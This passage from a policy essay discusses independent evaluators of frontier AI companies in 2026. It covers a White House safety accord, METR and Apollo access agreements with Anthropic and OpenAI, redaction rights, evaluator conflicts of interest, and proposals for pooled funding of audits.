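None of these remedies helps a researcher whose contract forbids her to mention a bad test result. Companies can drop such terms, as OpenAI did with most of its non-disparagement agreements. But they have good reasons to keep some information secret, such as details that would help someone misuse a model. An outside evaluator can see the secret evidence and publish a conclusion, which may make the judgement less biased and the public better informed.

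In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with the White House that included independent audits. Duball describes it as a form of self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

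Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define independence or explain how to handle auditors' own conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. Desai's firm sells AI audits and might gain from stricter standards, as the article discloses, but anyone can check the complaint by reading the accord.

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, and that a team from METR now has access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

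METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to report that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, which is more than they would learn from an employee bound to silence, but they have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

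On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise in September to give evaluators the same access as employees.

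Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for accountants, who can't audit people they have lived with or dated. This is a reasonable objection to relying on METR alone, but a weaker one to using it at all, because few people both understand frontier models well and have no friends who build them.

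### Who pays the evaluators

Evaluators also need funding, and the companies they evaluate have most of the available money. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, but some others don't. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

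Financial auditing shows how an auditor's other business can create a conflict of interest. According to Cain's dissertation, by 2000 many accounting firms earned more from consulting than from auditing, often for the same clients. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to correct or expose hundreds of millions of dollars in overstated profits. Accenture helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so a finding that led to a long pause could hurt that business as well as annoy a client.

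*The disinformation playbook* suggests having an intermediary, such as an independent government agency, collect money from industry and pass it to vetted researchers. All six companies in the accord could pay into one fund, which would choose an evaluator for each. A company that disliked a report could not then hire a more agreeable evaluator next time. The fund might need a law to make companies pay and give evaluators access, and its managers would need protection from lobbying. The managers would have to decide whether an evaluator could later take a job at a company it had evaluated.

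Even a well-funded evaluator can't answer every question about a pause. METR can estimate how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which bears on how urgent a pause might be, but that estimate won't show whether China would comply with a treaty. On that question, governments could consult former weapons inspectors and arms control specialists, who know more about verifying treaties than most AI researchers and usually have less at stake in the answer.
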